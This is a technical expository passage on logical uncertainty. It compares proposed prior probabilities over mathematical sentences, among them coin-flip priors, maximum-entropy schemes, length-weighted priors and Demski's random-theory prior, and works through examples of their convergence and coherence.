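The theorem also applies to two extensions of PA. If A and B are independent, then PA with A and PA with B both meet the conditions, and so do PA with ¬A and PA with ¬B. Combining a computable relabelling for the first pair with one for the second gives a computable relabelling of PA that carries A to B. The proof that no coherent probability is neutral needs only three relabellings, which carry A to "A and B", to "A and ¬B" and to ¬A, so it still works if we allow only computable relabellings.

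The conditions do exclude some theories. *There are no minimal essentially undecidable Theories* describes a theory whose algebra has the same structure as PA's but which is decidable, meaning that a program can always tell whether a sentence is provable in it. A relabelling between the two algebras exists, but no program can compute it, because such a program would turn the decision procedure for that theory into one for PA, which is undecidable.

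### Whether the choice of language carries information

A defender of neutral priors can accept all this and reply that an agent's language is not arbitrary. Halpern and Koller take their results as some support for the view that a choice of representation expresses a bias about the world, and they compare it to the bias that any machine learning system needs to generalise. *Invariant Equivocation* similarly argues that the number of possible worlds depends on the agent's evidence and not on whim. This is somewhat plausible for the ball in the box, since people who have separate words for light and dark blue but only one for red may well have seen more blue balls than red ones.

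Halpern and Koller also object to this view. They consider two agents that have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, but can both describe the distance to a tree. If language carries information, the agents may have to disagree about the distance, and each would have to change its opinion on switching sensors, although neither has observed anything.

The objection is stronger in mathematics. Suppose two people accept PA, and one has a basic word for "prime" while the other defines it using multiplication. Each can translate everything the other says and prove that the translation is correct, so neither has evidence that the other lacks. But their vocabularies can make them disagree about whether a remote digit of π is 7. If the language has only the word "7", there are two possible worlds, and a uniform prior gives 7 a probability of 1/2. Adding "prime digit" makes three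 worlds, because 7 is prime, and the probability falls to 1/3. With a word for each of the ten digits, it is 1/10. The digits computed so far favour 1/10, but that evidence comes from calculation and would be just as good for someone whose language had only the word "7".

Mathematical vocabulary reflects experience, since mathematicians tend to keep definitions that have helped them prove things. But a definition can be useful in proofs even if the sentences containing it are not true half the time. If the experience behind a definition does bear on how often such sentences are true, the agent can state it as a premise, which should then count equally in any language.

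It seems more promising to use structure that relabellings need not preserve. Relabellings preserve "and", "or" and "not", but they need not map "A is provable" to the corresponding sentence about A's replacement. Saitou and Noguchi note that PA and ZF no longer have the same structure once we add the operation that takes A to "A is provable" to their algebras. An agent that takes provability into account can therefore distinguish the two theories without appealing to vocabulary, but this doesn't determine which probabilities it should assign. Relabellings also need not preserve the link between "every number has P" and its instances. The Gaifman condition uses that link, but it leaves no uncertainty in pure arithmetic.

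## Coin flips and maximum entropy after a limited search for proofs, 2012 to 2014

Between 2012 and 2014, several LessWrong contributors tried applying a neutral prior only after a time-limited search for proofs. Their agent gives probability 1 to the sentences it has proved and 0 to those it has refuted, then treats the rest evenly. Unlike a coherent agent, it can be uncertain about a distant digit of π.

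Benja Fallenstein suggested a scheme of this kind in 2012. It starts with all the ways of marking each sentence of PA, up to some length, as true or false, which Fallenstein called logical worlds. The agent goes through the first N theorems of PA, rules out every world that contradicts one of them, and gives the remaining worlds equal probability. Many of the remaining worlds are impossible. For instance, if N is too small for the theorems to include a refutation of "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime", that sentence is true in some of them.

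If we keep the set of sentences fixed and let N grow, the probabilities eventually stop changing, because there are only finitely many worlds and PA refutes each one either at some finite point or never. Fallenstein did not know whether the probabilities also approach a limit as the set of sentences grows.

### A coin for every sentence

Vanessa Kosoy arrived at much the same idea in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014), a post about measuring how well agents make decisions, and credited Fallenstein with having had it first. Kosoy's version covers all sentences at once. We toss a fair coin for each sentence to decide whether to mark it true or false, which gives a random truth assignment. Let P₀ be the resulting distribution. For a number D, which Kosoy calls the depth of analysis,

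$$P_D(A) = P_0(A \text{ is true} \mid \text{the assignment has no contradiction of length at most } D).$$

Equivalently, we can toss all the coins, look for contradictions of length at most D, and repeat until we find none. P_D(A) is the chance that A is true in the first assignment that passes.

There are infinitely many coins, but only finitely many sentences, say k, are short enough to appear in a contradiction of length at most D. The other coins don't affect the test, and the k relevant ones can land in 2ᵏ ways. If PA is consistent, at least one of these ways passes, so a random assignment passes with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. We can therefore condition on passing without dividing by zero, and repeated tossing produces a passing assignment after finitely many rounds with probability 1. A computer could in principle work out the result, but a thousand relevant sentences already have about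 10³⁰¹ truth assignments.

This depends on what "length" means, as one commenter pointed out. If X has a billion symbols, then X and "not X" contradict each other in a single step, but writing them down takes about two billion symbols. Kosoy's definition has to count symbols, because if it counted steps, every sentence would form a short contradiction with its negation. There are infinitely many such pairs, each with its own coins, so the chance that none of them clashes would be 0.

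### Sentences longer than the bound

A sentence with more than D symbols cannot appear in a contradiction of length at most D, so the search does not constrain its coin flip and its probability is exactly 1/2. Keynes's objection therefore applies again, because three such sentences that exclude each other have probabilities that add up to 3/2.

The agent also assigns incoherent probabilities to conjunctions. For moderately large D, it has refuted "0 = 1" and gives it probability 0. But we can choose a sentence B so long that "0 = 1 and B" exceeds the bound, and the agent gives this conjunction probability 1/2. A bookmaker could therefore sell the agent a bet on the conjunction that is certain to lose.

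Kosoy mainly wanted the probabilities for estimating numbers, and chose a method of estimation that tolerates these mistakes. Write a number x between 0 and 1 in binary. The estimate is

$$E_D(x) = \sum_{k \ge 1} 2^{-k}\, P_D(\text{digit } k \text{ of } x \text{ is } 1).$$

Suppose the agent has worked out that x begins 0.101 and gives every later digit a probability of 1/2 of being 1. The known digits contribute 1/2 + 1/8 and the rest contribute 1/16, so the estimate is 11/16. Errors in the remote digits hardly matter, because the digits after the k-th together contribute at most 2⁻ᵏ. If PA settles every digit of x, the estimate converges to x as D grows.

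A reader asked why Kosoy had not used the ordinary expected value, which multiplies each possible fraction by the probability that x equals it and adds the results. Kosoy replied that a long fraction takes a long sentence to state, so infinitely many sentences of the form "x equals this fraction" would have probability 1/2 and the sum would be infinite.

### Removing the bound

As D grows, every theorem eventually gets probability 1 and every refutable sentence gets 0. For independent sentences, we can't simply drop the bound and condition on having no contradiction with PA. An assignment consistent with PA must mark every theorem true, and the coins for n different theorems all land that way with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Consistent assignments therefore have probability 0 under P₀, and conditioning on them would again mean dividing by zero. For an independent sentence X and finite D, P_D(X) is a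 ratio of two positive numbers that both shrink towards 0 as D grows, which leaves open whether the ratio converges.

Abram Demski, who had a proposal of his own for a prior over sentences, argued that it may not. Let X be an independent sentence whose current probability is 1/2. Pick a sentence Y so complicated that neither Y nor "Y implies X" has figured in any contradiction the agent has found so far. Now the agent finds the contradiction

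$$\{\,Y,\ \text{"Y implies X"},\ \text{"not X"}\,\}.$$

A quarter of the assignments in which X is false make both Y and "Y implies X" true, and the agent discards them. It discards none of the assignments in which X is true. The new probability of X is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot 1/2} = \frac{4}{7},$$

or about 0.57. There are infinitely many sentences Y to choose from, and a late discovery moves the probability just as far as an early one. More generally, the contradiction takes a probability r to 4r/(3 + r), which equals r only if r is 0 or 1. Demski concluded that if the probability of X has a limit, the limit must be 0 or 1.

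Someone replied by asking what happens if X is a new symbol that no axiom mentions. Every consistent assignment with X true then has a counterpart with X false, so the probability ought to stay at 1/2. Demski accepted the symmetry but took it as evidence that there is no limit, since a limit of 0 or 1 would violate it. The response was that the symmetry holds at every depth, at least approximately, so the probability should converge to 1/2.

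Demski's calculation considers a single contradiction, but the same three sentences produce others. X also contradicts the denial of "Y implies X", because a true sentence follows from anything. Finding this contradiction lowers the probability of X from 4/7 to 2/5. "Not Y" contradicts the same denial, and finding that too returns the probability to 1/2. If the agent finds all three contradictions at the same depth, the probability of X stays at 1/2. The argument therefore needs a reason why the agent would find the compensating contradictions at a different time, and Demski did not give one.

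The symmetry argument also has a gap. Replacing X with "not X" makes a sentence slightly longer, so some contradictions appear at a slightly smaller D than their mirror images. The delay is only one or two symbols, but the number of sentences grows exponentially with length, so at any D a very large number of contradictions may lack their mirror images. The reply also doesn't cover "PA is consistent", which has many connections to the axioms. Some relabelling of arithmetic exchanges it with its negation, but relabellings can change the lengths of sentences, and the coin-flip prior depends on those lengths.

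For Fallenstein's worlds, adding sentences in a bad order can prevent convergence, even if the agent recognises every contradiction. Suppose the stock contains only X, so that there is one world with X true and one with X false. Adding "X and Y", where Y is independent of PA together with X, splits the world in which X is true and leaves the other whole, so the probability of X rises to 2/3. Two more additions of the same kind raise it to 4/5 and then 8/9. If we then add six sentences of the form "not X and Z", each of which splits every world in which X is false, there are 8 worlds with X true and 64 with X false, and the probability of X falls to 1/9. We can keep the probability swinging like this forever and still add every sentence of arithmetic at some point, because any one sentence can at most double the number of worlds with X true or with X false.

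Adding sentences in order of length is much less contrived and may keep the two sides balanced. Kosoy could neither prove nor disprove convergence. The discussion ended there, and nobody seems to have published a proof either way since.

### Two ways around the problem

One commenter on Kosoy's post described a process that always has a limit. It lists the sentences from shortest to longest and tosses a coin for each in turn. After each toss, it searches for contradictions, checking longer and longer proofs as it goes on. Whenever it finds one, it reverses the choice for the last-listed sentence involved and searches again. The choice for the first sentence eventually stops changing, then the choice for the second, and so on, so the limit is a complete, consistent theory. The probability of a sentence is the chance that this theory contains it.

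The process converges, but it does not treat sentences neutrally. Suppose PA proves that exactly one of three sentences independent of PA is true, and the search finds this proof quickly. The sentence that comes first in the list gets probability 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. Mistakes can also permanently affect the probabilities of other sentences. Suppose the first sentence is false but has only a long refutation, and the search quickly finds that it implies the second, which is independent of PA. If the first coin marks the first sentence true, the process must mark the second true as well. When it later finds the refutation, it reverses the first choice, but nothing requires it to change the second. The second sentence ends up true for three of the four results of the two coins, so it gets probability 3/4 only because a false sentence implies it.

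Kosoy soon tried something different in *Logical thermodynamics* (2014). There the agent averages over all assignments of probabilities that respect "and", "or" and "not". It gives each assignment p a weight of

$$e^{-E(p)/T},$$

where E(p), the energy, is higher the more p conflicts with the proofs, and long proofs count for less. The temperature T controls how much logical uncertainty remains. At high temperatures the agent largely ignores the proofs, while near zero it considers only assignments of the lowest energy.

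The average runs over infinitely many dimensions, and Kosoy left open whether it is well defined, but suggested that one could calculate it for a finite set of sentences and let the set grow. If the lowest-energy assignments for a finite set closed under "and" and "not" are those that respect every theorem, then at zero temperature the average gives equal weight to every consistent world, and the question is again whether Fallenstein's probabilities converge.

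### A robot that proves theorems as it goes

Manfred's *logical uncertainty kind of a proposal at least* reached similar numbers from the principle of maximum entropy. In that post, a robot has to name the last digit of the trillionth prime. It starts by giving every sentence of interest a probability of 1/2, so it has an answer even if it gets only a few milliseconds. It then proves theorems for as long as it can, and after each one it switches to the maximum entropy prior given what it has proved so far.

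For an ideal reasoner, if A implies B, then "A and B" is as probable as A. Manfred lets the robot apply this rule only to implications it can reach within a set number of steps from the axioms. The robot keeps all the other rules of probability and always treats "A and B" as a conjunction. It therefore avoids the coin-flip prior's mistake with "0 = 1 and B", giving that sentence probability 0 as soon as it has refuted "0 = 1".

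Manfred's example has three sentences, A, B and C. Each theorem rules out some of the eight combinations of true and false, and the remaining combinations are equally probable.

| What the robot has just proved | Combinations left | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
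| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The three probabilities initially add up to 3/2, as in Keynes's objection, but this breaks no rule here because the robot has not yet proved that the sentences exclude each other. Once it proves that exactly one is true, the probabilities add up to 1. The order of the theorems affects only the intermediate probabilities.

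The last theorem raises the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/3, even though it does not mention A. It rules out the combination in which B and C are true and A is false. So the robot has to keep track of every sentence with a proved link to A, every sentence linked to those, and so on. As the robot proves more, this set may grow to include most of the sentences it is considering.

Manfred asked readers to work out, as an exercise, whether a new theorem can make the right answer less probable. The table shows that it can. If A is the true sentence, proving that A and B exclude each other lowers A's probability from 4/7 to 2/5, and the next theorem lowers it to 1/4, below the 1/2 the robot started with. Evidence can mislead anyone who reasons with probabilities, so this is not a fault in itself, but a robot that runs out of time halfway may do worse than one that never started.

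For the last digit of the trillionth prime, the robot begins with 1,024 combinations of true and false for the ten possible digits. Proving that at least one digit is correct removes only one combination. To lower each digit's probability to 1/10, the robot must also show that no two digits can both be correct, which takes 45 theorems if it considers one pair at a time. If it then refutes 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, it gives each remaining digit a sensible probability of 1/4.

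### Twenty lemmas

Suppose a mathematical argument rests on twenty lemmas and the robot has proved no relation between them. There are 2²⁰ combinations of true and false, so the robot gives "all twenty lemmas are true" a probability of

$$2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

That is reasonable for twenty unrelated guesses. But the robot gives the same answer if one of the lemmas, L, implies the other nineteen and it has not yet discovered this. "All twenty are true" is then equivalent to L, to which the robot assigns probability 1/2, so it would bet on L at even odds and against an equivalent sentence at a million to one.

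We might expect the robot to correct this by raising the probability of the conjunction once it finds the implications. Instead it lowers L. When it has proved that L implies k of the other lemmas, 2¹⁹⁻ᵏ combinations remain in which L is true, and all 2¹⁹ in which L is false. Therefore

$$P(L) = \frac{2^{19-k}}{2^{19-k} + 2^{19}} = \frac{1}{2^k + 1}.$$

The first implication lowers the probability of L to 1/3, and the second lowers it to 1/5. After all nineteen, L and the conjunction both have probability 1/524,289. This is about twice the conjunction's original probability, but L started at 1/2 and is now almost certainly false.

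This is partly reasonable, since a claim with many uncertain consequences can fail in many ways. But mathematicians who discover that a conjecture would settle nineteen other problems do not usually conclude that it is hopeless. They may know that the nineteen statements tend to be true or false together, whereas the robot treats them as independent apart from the implications it has proved.

The same thing happens when L is a general law, such as "every number has P", and the robot also considers k of its instances. Once the robot notices that L implies them, the probability of L falls to 1/(2ᵏ + 1), which is 1/1025 for ten instances. Proving the instances one by one raises the probability again, but proving all ten only returns it to its starting value of 1/2. While several instances are still undecided, the probability of the next one also stays close to 1/2, so the robot cannot learn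 from examples any better than someone who gives every possible world equal weight.

Kosoy had guessed that under the coin-flip prior a law would approach probability 1 if PA could prove each of its instances. The robot's example does not support this guess.

### Weighting sentences by length

In December 2013, Paul Christiano and others looked for a better prior at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of reliable AI. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) describes a mathematician with finite memory who considers only a limited pool of sentences. The mathematician is required to give equivalent sentences equal probabilities only when a proof of their equivalence uses only sentences in the pool, much as with Gaifman's finite stock of sentences.

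The participants wanted a prior that a computer could calculate and quickly adjust to a new axiom. They also wanted the probabilities to approach a coherent limit as the pool grew, regardless of the order in which sentences were added. Equal weights on worlds fail this requirement, as the swings between 8/9 and 1/9 show. The participants also required a sentence with ℓ symbols to have probability at least 2⁻ˡ, unless coherence forces it to 0. The robot breaks this rule for a law of 20 symbols as soon as it considers twenty instances, because the law's probability is then 1/(2²⁰ + 1).

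At the workshop, Christiano suggested maximising a kind of entropy that gives short sentences more weight. Christiano's report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* made the idea more definite. MIRI's *New report* (2014) described the approach as a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations, with logical consistency constraints loose enough for a bounded reasoner to satisfy.

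Manfred summarised the method in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* (2014). The agent picks a finite pool of sentences along with their negations. It imposes only consistency conditions that it can check quickly for pairs of sentences, such as giving A and "not not A" the same probability. It also starts with a weight μ for each sentence, which is greater for shorter ones. Finally it chooses the probabilities P that satisfy the conditions and are closest to these weights, in the sense of minimising the cross-entropy

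$$-\sum_{\varphi} \mu(\varphi) \log P(\varphi),$$

where φ ranges over the pool. The logarithm heavily penalises probabilities near 0, and the penalty is larger for short sentences.

If a sentence and its negation have equal weight and the agent knows nothing else about them, each gets probability 1/2, however long they are. Length matters when there are more than two alternatives. Suppose A, B and C have 10, 11 and 12 symbols, the weight halves with each extra symbol, and each sentence has the same weight as its negation. If the agent knows that exactly one of the three is true, minimising the cross-entropy gives them probabilities of about 0.415, 0.342 and 0.243, whereas the robot would give each 1/3.

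The method takes much less computation than counting truth assignments. A thousand sentences form about half a million pairs, which a computer can check easily. But checks on pairs can miss a contradiction among three sentences. If A, B and C exclude each other, giving each of them probability 1/2 satisfies the condition for every pair, since no pair adds up to more than 1. The agent notices the problem only if it also considers a sentence like "A or B", which would need probability 1, leaving C with probability 0. Manfred observes that there are many possible conditions between these pairwise checks and full consistency, so an agent with more time can catch more contradictions.

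The method also handles the twenty lemmas better. If the pool contains only the lemmas and their negations, each lemma starts at 1/2. Proving that L implies another lemma requires only that L be no more probable than that lemma, which is already true when both are at 1/2. L therefore stays at 1/2 after all nineteen implications are proved. This happens because the method adds up a penalty for each sentence and doesn't count combinations of sentences. If the agent later considers "all twenty lemmas are true" and recognises that it is equivalent to L, it must give both the same probability, but that probability need not fall to one in half a million.

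The important change for learning is that the starting weights favour short sentences. Manfred considers these weights essential to any guarantee that the agent will learn from examples. Suppose a law with 20 symbols starts with the probability the workshop asked for, 2⁻²⁰, and that its instances behave like fair coin flips if the law is false. After twenty positive instances, the law's probability is about 1/2, and after thirty it is about 0.999. The probability can't rise this way under a prior that starts the law at 0 or lowers its probability further with each instance considered.

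Even an agent with such a prior may learn less if it looks for proofs first. Christiano called this a paradox of ignorance, and *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* discusses it. Suppose two agents both give a law probability 1/100. The less capable one has not worked out any instances and treats them as coin tosses unless the law holds. When it learns of ten positive instances, it raises the law's probability to about 0.91. The more capable agent had already proved those ten instances when it settled on 1/100, so hearing about them again doesn't change its probability. It has to gather evidence about harder instances to reach the same confidence.

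The post argues that this may be justified, because the more capable agent knows other reasons why the ten instances are true and so needs the law less to explain them. One commenter replied that if each instance had its own unrelated reason, it would seem an odd coincidence that all ten were true, so the law should still become more probable. Another possible answer is that the more capable agent should not have started at 1/100. If it had started with the first agent's prior and conditioned on each instance after proving it, it would also have reached 0.91. An agent that chooses a neutral distribution over the remaining sentences only after searching for proofs ignores the evidence from the instances it proved.

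Manfred had "unresolved reservations" about the starting weights, because the agent has no evidence that longer sentences are less likely to be true. The weights also make the probabilities depend on the choice of language again. In the example with three alternatives, C had 12 symbols and a probability of 0.243. If the agent introduces a one-symbol abbreviation for C, the same calculation gives C a probability of 0.50 and lowers A's from 0.415 to 0.30, although the agent has proved nothing new about any of the alternatives.

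## Random theories built from short sentences, 2012 to 2015

A coherent prior must make some independent sentences more probable than others, and infinitely many sentences cannot have equal positive weights that add up to 1. Several researchers therefore gave up uniformity and favoured short sentences. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) did this for a whole language by building theories at random and giving each sentence the probability that a theory built this way contains it. Christiano's starting weights later favoured short sentences within a finite pool.

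Demski took the idea from Ray Solomonoff's universal prior for sequences of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's method feeds coin tosses to a general-purpose computer as if they were a program, and gives each sequence the probability that the computer prints it, so sequences with short programs are more probable. If we number all sentences and let the nth bit record whether the nth sentence is true, nothing in this prior connects the bits by logic, and an agent that had accepted A would still give "not A" some probability. The computer also has to print the bits in order, whereas a search for proofs finds theorems out of order and may never settle the next sentence on the list.

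### Drawing a theory

Demski's process builds sentences piece by piece with a random grammar. At each point it chooses among forms such as "not …", "… and …" and "for all x, …" with fixed probabilities, until there is nothing left to fill in. Each further piece multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below 1, so long sentences are rare. The language has infinitely many predicate symbols p₁, p₂, p₃, …, and the grammar writes their numbers digit by digit. Each of the ten digits has probability 1/11, and so does stopping. The number in p₇ therefore has probability 1/121, and the number in p₁₂₃₄ has probability 1/161,051.

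The process then builds a theory as follows:

1. Draw a sentence from the grammar.
2. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences accepted so far, and otherwise accept it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever accepts it. We can start the process with no sentences or with the axioms of PA.

The resulting probabilities are coherent. Every sentence has a positive chance on each draw, so with probability 1 the grammar eventually produces all of them. If the process rejects a sentence A, the sentences accepted so far imply "not A", so the process will accept "not A" when that comes up. It can never accept both, so the finished theory is consistent and contains each sentence or its negation. A theorem never contradicts a consistent theory, so it gets probability 1. If A and B exclude each other, the theory contains at most one of them, and it contains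 "A or B" exactly when it contains one of the two, so the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B).

### Three sentences and their lengths

Suppose the theory so far implies that exactly one of A, B and C is true, and the grammar draws them with weights 4, 2 and 1. If we ignore all other sentences, whichever of the three comes up first rules out the other two. Therefore

$$P(A) = \frac{4}{4+2+1} = \frac{4}{7}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{2}{7}, \qquad P(C) = \frac{1}{7}.$$

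A uniform prior would give each 1/3. The probabilities add up to 1, so Keynes's objection does not apply, but A's advantage comes entirely from its length.

The grammar also draws negations. Suppose a negation sign halves the weight, so that "not A", "not B" and "not C" have weights 2, 1 and 1/2. If "not A" is drawn first, only B and C remain possible. The theory then includes B if the next relevant draw is B or "not C", which have a total weight of 2.5, and includes C if that draw is C or "not B", which have a total weight of 2. Over all the cases, including negations brings the probabilities of A, B and C closer together.

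An abbreviation has a much larger effect. Suppose we add a short name for C, with weight 8, and put its definition among the starting axioms. C now wins if the grammar draws either form, so its total weight rises from 1 to 9.

| Sentences the grammar can draw | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| A, B, C and their negations | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| A, B, C and a short name for C | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

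The abbreviation makes C the most probable of the three, as it did with Christiano's weights. In the full prior, infinitely many other sentences also affect the probabilities of A, B and C, so the values would differ from these, but they would still depend on length in the same way.

The choice of basic words can make one answer to a yes-or-no question more probable than the other. Let "even" be a basic word and let "odd" mean "not even". If a negation sign halves a sentence's weight and no other sentences matter, "this digit is even" has probability 2/3. In a language where "odd" is the basic word, the same claim has probability 1/3. Renaming a predicate also changes the weights. Changing p₇ to p₁₂₃₄ divides a sentence's weight by 1,331 each time the symbol occurs. Short descriptions have often worked well in science, which may be a good reason to prefer simple hypotheses, but it doesn't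 determine which words should be basic.

### A positive probability for every consistent sentence

If a sentence A is consistent with the starting axioms, the process may draw it first, so P(A) is at least the grammar's probability of producing A. Every consistent sentence therefore has a positive probability. This includes "some x is related to every y", whose probability tends to 0 as the number of objects grows if all worlds have equal weight. Any finite list of consistent axioms also has a positive probability, because we can join them into one sentence.

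The guarantee also helps with learning. Manfred's robot lowers the probability of a general law each time it notices another undecided instance. Under Demski's prior, the law keeps a minimum probability that depends only on its length, however many instances the agent considers, so positive instances can then raise the law's probability.

There is a limit to how far they raise it. Demski concedes that the probability of a generalisation need not approach 1 as confirmed instances accumulate. We can see why by starting with PA and adding a new predicate P. Let R be the following sentence:

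*PA is inconsistent, and a number has P exactly when it is smaller than every number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1.*

R is consistent with PA, since PA cannot refute its own inconsistency, so R has positive probability. For each particular number n, PA proves that no number from 0 to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. R therefore implies that 0 has P, that 1 has P, and so on for every number we can name. But R also implies that some number lacks P, namely the first one that encodes such a proof. This number exists only in nonstandard models, where it is larger than every ordinary number.

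No confirmed instance can count against R. If "every number has P" starts at 0.01 and R starts at 0.0001, the agent's confidence in the law can never exceed

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.0001} \approx 0.99.$$

The law is much shorter than R, so the ceiling may be close to 1, but other rivals of this kind lower it further. Demski remarks that such a ceiling fits the meaning of first-order sentences, which allow for nameless objects, though it seems undesirable elsewhere. The ceiling is a defect for arithmetic, where we want to know about the ordinary numbers. The prior violates the Gaifman condition there because it gives "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1" a positive probability but gives every finite disjunction of its instances probability 0.

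### Sampling with longer and longer checks

Nobody can carry out the rejection step exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation gives the search for contradictions a time limit and keeps raising it. To estimate P(A), it goes through these steps:

1. Set the time limit t to 1.
2. Draw sentences one at a time. After each draw, spend time t looking for a contradiction, and drop the latest sentence if one turns up.
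3. Stop when the theory contains A or "not A", and record which it is.
4. Clear the theory, increase t by 1 and return to step 2.

The estimate is the share of runs that ended with A. Some early runs will use inconsistent theories because the search stopped too soon. But every contradiction has a finite proof, so the chance of missing one falls towards 0 as t grows. Runs that miss no contradiction eventually far outnumber the others, so the estimate approaches P(A). The prior is therefore limit computable.

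The time limit also lets the agent be uncertain about theorems. Suppose PA refutes "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" but the search is too short to find the refutation. The procedure then treats the sentence the same way as an independent one, based on its length and its known connections to other sentences. Demski expects a generalisation with a long, undiscovered proof to become more probable as the agent confirms instances, but says that making this precise requires further assumptions about the approximation.

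Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that an approximation may converge to a coherent prior even if it gives a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof. Someone who has to bet before finding the proof therefore needs a guarantee about the intermediate estimates as well as convergence.

### Requiring a named example

Hutter, Ng, Lloyd and Uther's 2012 prior removes the ceiling on confirmation because it satisfies the Gaifman condition. It also satisfies a version of Cournot's principle, under which only impossible things should have probability 0. The strong form of the principle requires every sentence that has a model to have positive probability.

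Hutter and colleagues show that the strong form can conflict with the Gaifman condition. In a language whose only name is a, the sentence "a has P, but something lacks P" has models, but in all of them the object that lacks P is nameless. The Gaifman condition rules out such models, so the sentence must have probability 0. Their prior therefore gives positive probability only to sentences that have a model in which, whenever some object fits a description, a named object fits it too. Once the agent accepts the axioms of PA, this prior gives "PA is inconsistent" probability 0, while Demski's prior keeps that sentence possible.

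Besides a construction that picks one model for each sentence, Hutter and colleagues give one that settles sentences one at a time. Whenever it makes "every x has φ" false, it immediately chooses a named object and makes φ false of that object. This guarantees the Gaifman condition but excludes some possibilities, since another object might have been the only exception. To restore them, the construction runs once for every sentence that has a suitable model, making that sentence true first, and mixes the results with positive weights that add up to 1.

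They also conclude that a prior needs to include quantified sentences even if the agent only wants to predict the next instance, because equal weights on combinations of instances make learning impossible.

### Extending partial beliefs

An agent often has definite probabilities for a few sentences and none for the rest. Hutter and colleagues fill in the others by choosing the distribution with the least relative entropy from a prior ξ. Suppose the agent has fixed probabilities for the sentences φ₁ to φₙ. These sentences divide the possibilities into cases ψ, one for each consistent combination of true and false. The method finds new probabilities for the cases and leaves everything within each case as it was:

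$$\hat{\mu}(\varphi) = \sum_{\psi} \hat{\mu}(\psi)\, \xi(\varphi \mid \psi).$$

For example, let A, B and C start at 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and suppose the agent then assigns A a probability of 0.4. The method divides the remaining 0.6 between B and C in their old ratio of 2 to 1, so they get 0.4 and 0.2. With a uniform starting prior, B and C would each get 0.3. If the agent is certain of every φ in its list, only one case remains and the method reduces to ordinary conditioning.

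The example shows that the result depends heavily on the prior ξ. Hutter and colleagues observe that "as uninformative as possible" can be defined only relative to a prior. Minimising relative entropy therefore preserves any neutrality or bias in the starting prior. It also preserves the Gaifman condition, so it can add information without losing the ability to confirm general laws.

The method can extend the agent's partial beliefs only if they are consistent with one another. Hutter and colleagues point out that this is easier to check when, for any two sentences on the list, either one implies the other or they exclude each other. The beliefs are then consistent if they meet two conditions. Refutable sentences must have probability 0, and when several mutually exclusive sentences each imply another sentence, their probabilities must add up to no more than the probability of the sentence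 they imply, or to exactly that probability if the implied sentence is true only when one of them is.

These constructions require the agent to know which sentences have a suitable model, and no program can always determine this. Hutter and colleagues call the reasoning agent that uses their prior "fictitious" and leave practical approximation as an open problem. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues cite work by Will Sawin and Demski to report that this prior has no computable approximation. Demski's prior does not satisfy the Gaifman condition, but it has a sampling procedure that converges.

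### Drawing programs that print sentences

*Inductive Coherence* sets out the modified Demski prior, which draws programs instead of single sentences. Coin tosses supply the program, and a universal computer runs it. The program may print a finite or infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, the process adds it. Otherwise, the process discards the list and draws again. With probability 1 this also produces a complete, consistent theory, so the resulting probabilities are coherent.

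If a program of k bits prints only the sentence A, and A is consistent with the starting axioms, then

$$P(A) \ge 2^{-k},$$

because the first k tosses may spell out that program. A long sentence with a regular structure can have a short program, so this minimum depends on how briefly we can describe the sentence instead of how many symbols it contains. The choice of universal computer still matters. However, one computer can run another's programs with the help of a translator of fixed length, so switching computers changes the minimum for every sentence by no more than a fixed factor.

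The same argument covers infinite lists. A program can run through the formulas of arithmetic and print PA's induction axiom for each, along with the axioms for addition and multiplication. If this program has 1,000 bits, the process draws it first with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so an agent that starts with no axioms gives all of PA at least that probability. Evidence can raise this probability, unlike the 0 that PA gets from independent coin flips.

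If the original prior uses only the language of arithmetic, it cannot guarantee all the axioms of PA in this way, because no consistent sentence in that language implies them all. No consistent finite set of sentences does either, since the set can be joined into one sentence. Any finite number of draws therefore leaves infinitely many induction axioms unproved, and a later draw may contradict one of them. Nothing guarantees a positive probability of avoiding every such contradiction.

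A richer language weakens this contrast. With spare predicate symbols, such as one for "true", a single sentence can imply the whole scheme, so the original prior gives the scheme a positive probability. But the process may draw that sentence's negation first. Suppose a program T prints only theorems, but PA cannot prove this. "T prints some false sentence" may then be consistent, because in a nonstandard model T might print something false after more steps than any ordinary number. If the original process accepts this sentence, it must reject "everything T prints is true". The modified prior can exclude T's list only if the sentences T actually prints conflict with the theory, and theorems never conflict with a consistent theory.

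At stage n, the approximation draws 2ⁿ strings of coin tosses, runs each for 2ⁿ steps and looks for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can print a sequence of theorems quickly enough, the stage-n probability of the nth theorem approaches 1, even if the proofs become far too long to find by stage n. By then, the approximation will almost certainly have drawn the program and discarded any earlier lists that conflict with it. It can therefore come to assign high probability to the program's theorems without checking each proof, which convergence alone does not guarantee.

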